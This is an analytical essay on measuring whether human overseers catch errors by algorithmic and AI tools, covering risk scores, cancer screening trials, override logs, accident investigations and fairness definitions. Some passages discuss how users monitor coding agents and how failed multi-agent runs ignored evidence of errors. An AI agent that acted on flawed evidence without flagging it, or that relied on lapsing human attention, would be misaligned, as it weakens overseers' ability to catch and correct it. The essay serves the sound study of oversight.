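The best-known evidence in favour of human overseers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that a technical fault had made the system miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. Lee and colleagues report that staff were reluctant to follow wrong scores even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

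The accidental fault served the same purpose as deliberately planted errors. The stakes were real, and staff weren't taking part in a test and had no reason to suspect a trick. They were also willing to seek a supervisor's approval, which shows that an extra step doesn't always stop people from objecting.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the system would have produced from correct inputs. The study shows how staff responded to faulty data, but not whether they noticed when a correctly calculated score was a bad guide to a child's safety. Those errors may be much harder to see. Staff could hear the caller's account and look at the family's records, so a score based on missing records might have looked odd to them. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no extra information like this, and they didn't catch the worst estimates.

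Staff could also appear to catch errors without checking the score. Suppose a worker ignores it and decides from the call and the records. Her decisions might match a correct score in 70% of cases and a miscalculated one in 50%, because a miscalculated score has less to do with the family's situation. She would then seem to reject wrong scores more often than correct ones. This could explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool.

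Under the break-even rule, a higher override rate for wrong scores also isn't enough to show that the overrides reduced harm overall. The hotline study is good evidence that experienced staff with their own sources of information can resist a malfunctioning system, but it doesn't show how many children they protected.

### Varying the score instead of hiding it

Deliberately showing staff wrong scores would test whether those scores mislead them, but it would be unethical when the decisions are real. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on college admissions. They trained two models with similar overall accuracy on slightly different past data, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but no applicant got a score that the researchers had reason to think was worse than the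 other model's.

Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, seeing the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the less favourable score, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment can't exclude an effect of that size.

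The officers may have given the score little weight, or generally relied on it but ignored small differences. The university had told them to use it only to decide which applications deserved early attention, so the result may not hold for scores that come with a recommendation.

The method could be more informative in fields where the right answer eventually becomes known. A hospital could install two versions of a head-scan tool that perform equally well, randomly choose which output the radiologist sees, and look at the scans on which the versions disagree. If the only answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", one version must be wrong about each of these scans. The hospital could then measure how much wrong outputs mislead the radiologist by comparing her decisions after correct and wrong outputs, without inventing any errors. However, it would only learn about errors that one version makes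 and the other doesn't.

### Mammograms with fewer readers

Breast screening partly solves the selective labels problem. Cancers that radiologists miss often cause symptoms before the next screening appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers, and a screening programme with access to a cancer registry can count them.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest rating, and one read each of the others. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary screening group. The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000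 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary screening group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

This is the comparison that a screening programme short of radiologists needs. It is less informative about oversight, because the AI group had both the software and fewer human readings. The AI may have made up for a loss caused by removing the second reader, or the second reader may have added little. A radiologist also read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody did.

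None of these trials compared human oversight with no oversight. The court trials varied whether the judge saw the score, the admissions experiment varied which score officers saw, and MASAI varied the software and the number of readers, but people made the final decisions in all of them. Removing oversight is difficult because the law may require a human decision, and few hospitals or courts would let software decide alone for the sake of a trial. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct how the AI would have performed alone, as in Wisconsin.

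### How people change during a trial

A judge who has seen 500 risk scores may use the next one differently from the first. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for such changes. In July 2026, they published recommendations for separating four effects.

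Suppose that in the twelfth month of a trial, doctors who have never had an AI tool are right in 80% of cases. Doctors who get it for the first time that month are right in 86%, and doctors who have had it all year are right in 83%. Doctors who had it for eleven months and then lost it are right in 78%.

- The immediate effect is 86 − 80 = 6 percentage points. It compares doctors who have just got the tool with doctors who have never had it.
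- The habituation effect is 83 − 86 = −3 points, the difference that a year of use makes to how doctors work with the tool.
- The global effect is 83 − 80 = 3 points, the sum of the other two. It is what a hospital gains by giving everyone the tool for a year.
- The skilling effect is 78 − 80 = −2 points. It shows what past use does to doctors who must work without the tool again.

A hospital that knew only the global effect might be satisfied with 3 points. It would learn from the other figures that the tool was twice as useful at first and that something had gone wrong since. Doctors might have started to accept everything, or they might have grown tired of false alarms and stopped looking. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which happened, because the two problems need opposite remedies.

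The effects a trial can measure depend on what it randomises:

| Chance decides | The trial measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases come with AI output | The effect on people who have AI in some of their cases | Habits carry over from one case to the next |
| Which people get AI | The global effect | It can't separate first reactions from habits |
| When each person starts and stops using AI | All four effects | It needs many people |

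The Wisconsin trial randomised cases, so the judge alternated between deciding with the score and without it. If the scores were changing the judge's habits, seeing them in only half of the cases might not have changed those habits fully, and what the judge learned from them might have influenced decisions in the other cases. An early test found no sign of carry-over between cases, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

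Their preferred design randomises when each person has the AI. Some people always have it, some never do, and the rest start or stop on staggered dates. If colleagues influence each other, whole departments may have to start and stop together. But in simulations where people gradually came to agree with the AI more, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising cases if this tendency was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. A hospital with ten radiologists would need to join a trial with many other hospitals.

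### When growing reliance looks like progress

Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias implies that an overseer can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and an overseer initially agrees with it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. After months of use, she agrees 90% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, she now misses 45 of the 50 errors instead of 40, but she wrongly overrides the AI 95 times instead of 190, so her accuracy rises from 77% to 86%.

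By the break-even rule, her growing reliance reduces harm overall unless a missed error is more than 19 times as bad as a false override. This is partly because she couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones to begin with. But a trial that measured only accuracy would show an improvement even though she caught half as many errors. If the trial showed her the AI's output in a random half of cases, her new habit of relying on it would be only about half as strong, so the trial would miss about 4.5 of the 9 points. If she instead lost trust whenever the AI made a mistake, the same trial would overstate how useful the AI would be in everyday use.

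A trial of oversight should report detection and false override rates separately for each period. It would also have to randomise how people carry out the oversight. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a group with no overseer would be hard to reconcile with the law, but a hospital could still randomly assign scans to one reviewer or two, or assign departments to different reading times.

Such a trial would have to be large. If the tool is wrong on 4% of scans and one radiologist catches 60% of the errors, 1.6% of scans end with an uncorrected error. If a second reviewer lowered this to 1.2%, the hospital would need about 14,000 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somebody would have to establish the correct diagnosis for all 28,000.

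## Records, interviews and accident investigations

Most hospitals could not run a trial with 28,000 scans. Records of ordinary use are much cheaper to collect, because the software can store every output along with the overseer's response. The simplest figure to calculate from these records is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject.

### Published override rates

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people based on 24 pieces of data about each person. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode its result in just under 1 in 100 cases. This low rate is weak evidence that clerks agreed with the algorithm, because in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

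Offices also differed in ways the average does not show. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates five risks, including violent reoffending and breaking the terms of prison leave, and the full version rates each as low, medium or high. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the prison service, estimates in the newspaper article *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021) that staff change the rating in only 1% of cases. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, he says the result matches the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases,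 if not more".

So the override rate could be 1% or as high as 5%. Neither figure comes from a log count, and it isn't clear whether Camps meant single ratings or whole assessments. An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), covers 104,604 full assessments from 2010 to 2021. Staff would have changed about 1,000 of these at a 1% rate and 5,200 at a 5% rate.

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. Eticas Research found in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it.

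AI agents produce a newer kind of record. A coding agent, for example, may ask its user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's own agent approved 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

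These are a company's figures about its own product, and most coding isn't a high-risk use. But they illustrate a problem with approval rates. The experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, moving from a gate to a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. That change would look like a collapse in supervision to someone who counted only approvals.

### Two overseers with the same override rate

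When the tool is wrong in 4% of 10,000 cases, our radiologist catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 3% of the correct outputs, for a total of 528 overrides. A colleague who catches no errors but wrongly rejects 5.5% of the correct outputs also makes 528 overrides.

| | Radiologist | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 528 | 528 |
| Overrides of wrong outputs | 240 | 0 |
| Errors among the 9,472 accepted outputs | 160 | 400 |
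| Harm, if a missed error counts five times as much as a false override | 1,088 | 2,528 |

Compared with the tool alone, the radiologist nearly halves the harm, while her colleague adds a quarter.

An override rate can still prove something when it is very low, because nobody can catch more errors than they make overrides. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

detection rate ≤ override rate / e

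If a tool is wrong on 4% of outputs and a radiologist overrides 1% of all outputs, the radiologist has caught at most a quarter of the tool's errors. A high override rate proves much less, because the overrides could all be mistakes.

Dribia Data Research compared RisCanvi's ratings with what prisoners later did. On the full version, 72% of the people who later committed a violent offence had not received a high rating for that risk, while 10% of the people who committed no violent offence had received one. About 6.8% of the people in the follow-up data reoffended violently. Among 1,000 such prisoners, about 49 ratings would be too low and 93 too high, for a total of 142 wrong ratings. Staff who changed 1% of all ratings could have corrected at most 10 of these, or 7%, and staff who changed 5% could have corrected at most 35%.

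That is a rough bound, and it shouldn't count too heavily against the staff. A prisoner can reoffend even when "medium" was the best estimate anyone could have made. The officials' percentages also cover all the risks together, and the audit counted every medium rating as low.

Staff can also disagree with the tool without an override appearing in the log. Pascual quotes a prison psychologist who says that a high rating doesn't necessarily keep someone in prison, because staff may shorten the leave or add an electronic tag instead. Staff also supply many of the tool's inputs, and some of these, such as whether a prisoner is hostile, are matters of judgement. A psychologist who finds a rating implausible could revise that answer, and the software would then produce a rating she agrees with.

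### What an organisation has to log

To tell the radiologist from her colleague, the hospital needs more than a count of rejected outputs:

- It should store each output as the tool produced it, along with the inputs and the software version. In the child-welfare hotline study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), researchers could identify the wrong scores only because correct ones were available for comparison.
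- It should record what happened later, such as a follow-up scan or a new diagnosis. Without that, nobody knows which overrides were justified.
- Overseers should give a short reason for each override, and also for a random share of the outputs they accept. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing is always less work.
- The software should record how long the case was open. This can't prove that anyone was paying attention, but forty scans approved in four minutes rule out a careful check.
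- An independent expert should review a random sample of cases without seeing what the tool or the overseer decided.

The review can start with the overrides, because checking a sample takes only an afternoon. In a random sample of 50, the expert would find about 23 of the radiologist's overrides justified and none of her colleague's. That is enough to distinguish the two, but not to calculate a detection rate, which also depends on errors among the accepted outputs.

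Errors are much rarer among the outputs the radiologist accepted. Suppose the expert confirms all 240 justified overrides, then reviews 500 of the 9,472 accepted outputs and finds 8 errors. That suggests about 152 missed errors among all the accepted outputs, and a detection rate of 240/392, or 61%. But because the sample contained only 8 errors, by chance alone the true number missed could be anywhere from about 65 to 300, and the detection rate anywhere from 44% to 79%. A hospital that wants a narrower range can review more cases, or sample more heavily from the scans on which the tool was least certain and weight the results accordingly.

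Outcomes are often the hardest data to obtain. Dribia Data Research had to combine a database of incidents inside prison with a much smaller one that followed people from their release in 2015 until 2020. The follow-up data omitted offences that prisoners committed while on leave, which were technically difficult to collect. The audit recommends systematically recording later incidents and reoffending, and reporting the tool's accuracy at least every six months. To learn about the algorithm's overseers as well as the algorithm, Catalonia would also need to analyse what staff did with each rating, which the audit's error rates leave out.

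Some prisoners may also have no rating for staff to oversee. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Staff either hadn't yet done one or had let it pass its six-month limit. An analyst who used only complete records would leave out most of these people. If staff fell behind when they were busiest, the remaining records would also make oversight look better than it was.

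The answer the radiologist logs before seeing the tool's is a fair baseline only if she takes it seriously. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading the baseline can be otherwise. In the experiment, people recruited online used a version of RisCanvi to estimate the risk that former prisoners would return to prison. The researchers scored how well participants ranked the former prisoners by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

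In one round, participants scored 0.582 before they saw the algorithm's estimate and 0.665 after, an apparent gain of 0.083. But a separate group who never saw an estimate scored 0.652, so the algorithm's real benefit may have been only about 0.013. Portela and colleagues suggest people put less effort into their first answers because they expected help. The group without help had only 17 members, so these numbers are imprecise.

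Logs of AI agents pose a different problem, because one task may involve dozens of steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, the log already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so people need to check the percentages. The results suggest that such logs often contain evidence for a person to find, but they don't show whether an overseer could find it in time, among hundreds of lines and without knowing that the run would fail.

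### Why overseers go along with the system

Even a complete log can't explain why people agree. For that, researchers have to ask them or watch them work.

AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish clerks were short of time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, combined statistics from 100 labour offices with interviews of officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal against the categorisation. Such a right would have shifted some of the work of noticing errors to the people they harmed. Those people have a stronger motive to object, but they would also need to know how the system had reached its result.

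In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) explains how blame can discourage overrides in VioGén and RisCanvi. An official who contradicts the system has to justify the decision to her superiors, and if a prisoner she released commits a crime, she alone is responsible. If she follows the system and it is wrong, people treat the result as a procedural failure or an unavoidable statistical error.

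Suppose an official thinks a rating is 90% likely to be wrong. If she overrides it, there is a 10% chance that she will be blamed for a mistake. If she accepts it, there is a 90% chance of a mistake, but nobody will blame her. An official who cares only about her own position will accept the rating, even if she is 99% sure it is wrong. More training in spotting errors wouldn't change this, because she has already spotted the error.

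Martínez Cristóbal concludes that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. That is more than the evidence supports, because the article is based on legal texts, audits and earlier research, with no interviews with officials or measurements of how many errors they catch. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. But the incentive the article describes is plausible, and it fits what the Polish clerks said.

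Official permission to disagree doesn't remove that incentive. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that 14 relied on human discretion as a safeguard. The developer of COMPAS, an American risk score for defendants and offenders, wrote that staff should be encouraged to override the score "as appropriate". Gemma Galdón, whose consultancy audits algorithms, told Pascual that leaving the decision to each user is a serious problem because some users will trust the software more and simply validate its result. She wants very clear instructions on when to follow it.

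Portela and colleagues also held focus groups, which included professionals who use RisCanvi. The professionals couldn't imagine handing the assessment over to a fully automated system, but they valued the algorithm for training, for consistency and as a second check on difficult cases. The researchers recommend making the algorithm easy to override and having the institution encourage professionals to do so. Ease matters because a form that takes ten minutes to fill in can also discourage overrides, even if no supervisor objects.

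Interviews are better at finding such obstacles than at measuring their effect. None of the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment believed that the tool had misled them, although its wrong answers had lowered their accuracy. People who fear their supervisors may also give researchers the official version. Combining interviews with records helps, for example by finding the offices with unusually low override rates in the log and then interviewing staff there and elsewhere. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025) studies Catalan prison boards in a similar way, combining data on their decisions with 18 interviews, because researchers know very little about how these boards decide.

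### When overseers lose the skill

An overseer with enough time and full authority may still become worse at a task because the AI has been doing part of it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date.

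The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

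If the patients in both periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 when working without the tool. That would be a serious loss for oversight, because the hospital relies on the same doctors to notice what the AI misses.

But the study wasn't a randomised test of skill loss. Every centre got the tool at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Such tools usually increase detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have lost more skill than the tool could make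 up for.

A trial that measured Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect could show whether the patients or the doctors had changed. Three months is also too short to tell whether such a decline continues, levels off or reverses once doctors notice it.

The result is still a good reason to retest overseers after they have used a tool for a while. A hospital could have its radiologists read comparable sets of scans without AI, once before it introduces the tool and every six months afterwards. It would need about 820 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it would have to pool the radiologists' results.

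### An operator who looked down

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in more detail than any routine log provides. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone, published its findings in 2019.

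The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle or an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

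No one could have used that alert, but the operator could have seen Herzberg on the road well before it. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

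It also listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and no adequate protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

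An inspector with a checklist could have confirmed most of what Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, because the operator had training, a brake and the authority to use it. The cameras also recorded how she did her job, but no one watched the footage.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable for Herzberg's death. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

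In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the position such people occupy after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of these disasters focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had made those mistakes likely.

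Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem in describing oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The Uber operator is a less clear example. By the NTSB's account, she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had some control. But Uber had her monitor the car alone, an uneventful task during which, as Sterz and colleagues noted, anyone's mind wanders. It seems fair to hold her responsible for using her phone and Uber responsible for relying on one person's unbroken attention.

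Who gets blamed also depends on how far back investigators look. Wang, Wen and colleagues found something similar when they analysed 88 failed runs by AI agents. People had already marked the decisive mistake in each run, but in 37 of them the researchers found an earlier step at which things had started to go wrong. The two methods can give different answers because the mistake that would have been easiest to correct needn't be the first. An overseer usually comes near the end of the sequence, so an investigator who looks for the last chance to prevent the harm will tend to focus on her.

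A test of oversight should examine the conditions the overseer worked under as well as the overseer. If someone else with normal abilities would probably have failed too, disciplining the overseer won't make the next patient or pedestrian safer.

### Did Tesla's recall work?

The Uber investigation explained one failure, but a regulator also has to find out whether a remedy works. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is responsible for watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for such a permissive system.

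In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and changed the software, adding more prominent alerts and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off.

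NHTSA had published no conclusion by late 2025. Its public file on RQ24-009 would contain any later decision.

The inquiry is unusual because it concerns whether an oversight measure worked after it reached real users. Crashes after the update show only that the remedy didn't prevent every failure. To find out how much it helped, NHTSA would need the number of crashes per million miles on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. For example, 20 crashes in 400 million miles after the update would be a big improvement if there had been 60 over the same distance before, but no improvement if there had been 20. The total number of crashes would also fall if the new alerts annoyed drivers into using Autopilot less, even if they didn't get any better at watching the road.

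### Arrests after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search had compared a blurred image from the shop's camera with a database of photos and returned his old driving licence photo among the candidates.

A second human check added almost nothing. The police showed six photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams, but she hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. Her confirmation wasn't independent, just as two reviewers' judgments aren't independent when the same pair of photos misleads them both. A different kind of evidence, such as where Williams had been at the time, could have cleared him.

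The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. It found that the police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing physical features. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

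These cases show how a check can fail even when several people take part. They can't show how often such checks fail, because the eight are only the cases that became known. People who plead guilty to a lesser charge, or who never learn that software picked them out, are unlikely to be counted.

Investigations also miss the cases where oversight worked, because nobody opens one when an officer correctly rejects a false match. For example, two police forces might each make three wrongful arrests in a year after false facial recognition matches. Officers in the first force received 100 false matches and rejected 97 of them, while officers in the second received three and rejected none. Investigators would examine three arrests in each city and might write very similar reports, despite the large difference in how often officers caught the errors.

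Organisations can record some of oversight's successes by asking overseers to report near misses, meaning errors they caught before anyone came to harm. These reports show which errors occur and which can be detected. But calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many errors nobody noticed, so a police force with many reported near misses may have excellent officers, a poor search system, or both.

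## Testing protection against discrimination when no correct answer is agreed

The Detroit police could eventually establish that Robert Williams hadn't stolen any watches, but a woman rejected for a job can rarely establish whether she was discriminated against. She may have lost to a better candidate, or the software may have marked her down for being a woman and the recruiter may have accepted the lower score. Her file can look the same either way. Yet oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety.

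Discrimination usually becomes visible only across many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness standard. The tool must select applicants from every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the company interviews four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the standard.

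But one more interview would have made the rates equal. With groups this small, a process that gave every applicant a 40% chance of an interview would still leave women below the 80% line about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%, a company would need about 360 applicants of each sex. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time never sees how the rates for men and women compare.

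### Two definitions that can't both hold

More data wouldn't settle the matter, because people also disagree about what to count. Suppose a bank's AI tool recommends approving or rejecting loans for 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and we somehow know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Tool approves | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 72 | 36 |
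| Tool rejects | 20 | 60 |
| Rejected, would repay | 8 | 24 |

Under one definition of fairness, which researchers call calibration, a recommendation should mean the same thing whoever gets it. The tool meets this definition because, in both groups, 90% of the people it approves and 40% of the people it rejects would repay.

Another definition is that people who would repay should face the same risk of wrongful rejection, whatever their group. The tool fails this test because it rejects 8 of the 80 people in group A who would repay (10%) and 24 of the 60 in group B (40%).

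A loan officer who oversees the tool could try to fix this. To bring the rate of wrongful rejections in group B down to 10%, she would have to approve 18 more people who would repay. If she can't tell which of the 60 rejected applicants those are, she has to approve 45 of them, and 27 of the 45 will default. The bank then approves 85 people in group B, of whom 54 (64%) repay. She has equalised the rates of wrongful rejection, but approved applicants in the two groups are no longer equally likely to repay.

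This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, p the share of approved applicants who would, and q the share of rejected applicants who would. Then

wrongful rejection rate = q × (p − b) / (b × (p − q))

If p and q are the same in both groups, this rate falls as b rises. So both definitions can hold only if the two groups would repay at the same rate, or if q is zero, meaning the tool never rejects anyone who would repay.

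The conflict also arises with real data. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk score for criminal defendants and found that it was well calibrated but wrongly rated Black defendants as risks more often than white defendants.

Hiding the protected trait from the software doesn't avoid the conflict. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) distinguishes disparate treatment (roughly, treating someone differently because of their group) from disparate impact (an apparently neutral policy hurting one group more). A system that ignores race or sex may avoid disparate treatment and still cause disparate impact. It can also become less accurate for one group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that risk scores may overestimate women's risk of reoffending when they ignore gender.

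### Whose definition binds the overseer

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer's job goes beyond checking the system against the accuracy figures in the provider's documentation, because Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In their view, the overseer need not adhere to the provider's statistical measure and should consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, that law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so it doesn't supply a replacement number. An overseer who sees the 75% figure may still conclude that the hiring process was fair, and the provider's rule alone can't prove her wrong. Providers, employers, lawmakers and judges may each have a different idea of the unbiased true outcome. There is no external standard for a court's own decisions, because the result of one legal procedure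 can only be checked by another, such as an appeal.

When no correct answer is agreed, an overseer's detection rate depends on who supplies the reference answer. Suppose she objects to 12 of 100 shortlists. By the provider's 80% rule, 20 of the shortlists are unfair, and she objected to 10 of those, so her detection rate is 50%. If a panel of discrimination lawyers would judge only 12 shortlists unfair, and she objected to 11 of those, the same objections give her a detection rate of 92%.

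Despite this disagreement, a hiring tool that rejects every woman is unfair by any definition an employer could defend, and an overseer who lets it through has failed. Testers can use obvious cases like this one without waiting for agreement on the rest, but they can infer little from a good result about how an overseer would handle a tool with a 75% ratio.

### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

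The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment described here on whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

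The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. Those seeking jobs had added up numbers for five minutes, and those seeking loans had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, the researchers first tried software designed to remove bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They left both out instead, so "fair" here means that the AI didn't use either trait.

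Without AI, the professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This slight preference disappeared with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but their detailed results show a weaker effect overall, with male professionals switching from favouring women to favouring men. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI left the German professionals' existing bias against Italians unchanged.

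The researchers had told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups were equally likely to follow their AI's advice, and rated their AIs about equally fair. This is further evidence against the idea that awareness protects people, because the warning was about the specific problem with the system.

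Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is true in the sense that some of the AI's bias reached the final choices. But they compared professionals who had AI with professionals who didn't, not with the AI alone. The professionals probably did reduce the AI's discrimination, much as choosing at random would have, because they followed even its strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. Reversing a random 45% of its choices would have left only a tenth of its preference for men.

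The bankers also missed out on most of the benefit the AI could have given them. Bankers working alone got back 109 points on average for each loan of 100, which was no better than choosing at random. Following the fair AI would have got them 115 and following the generic AI 120, but bankers who had either AI still got between 107 and 110. The generic AI's advantage over the fair one may be exaggerated, because the models had learned from the same pool of applicants and the researchers had no separate data to test them on. Still, the setup captures a real conflict, because a banker who believed the figures would have earned less by refusing to discriminate.

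In interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that the interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. If an organisation tells its staff to prevent discrimination but rewards them only for performance, they may well put performance first.

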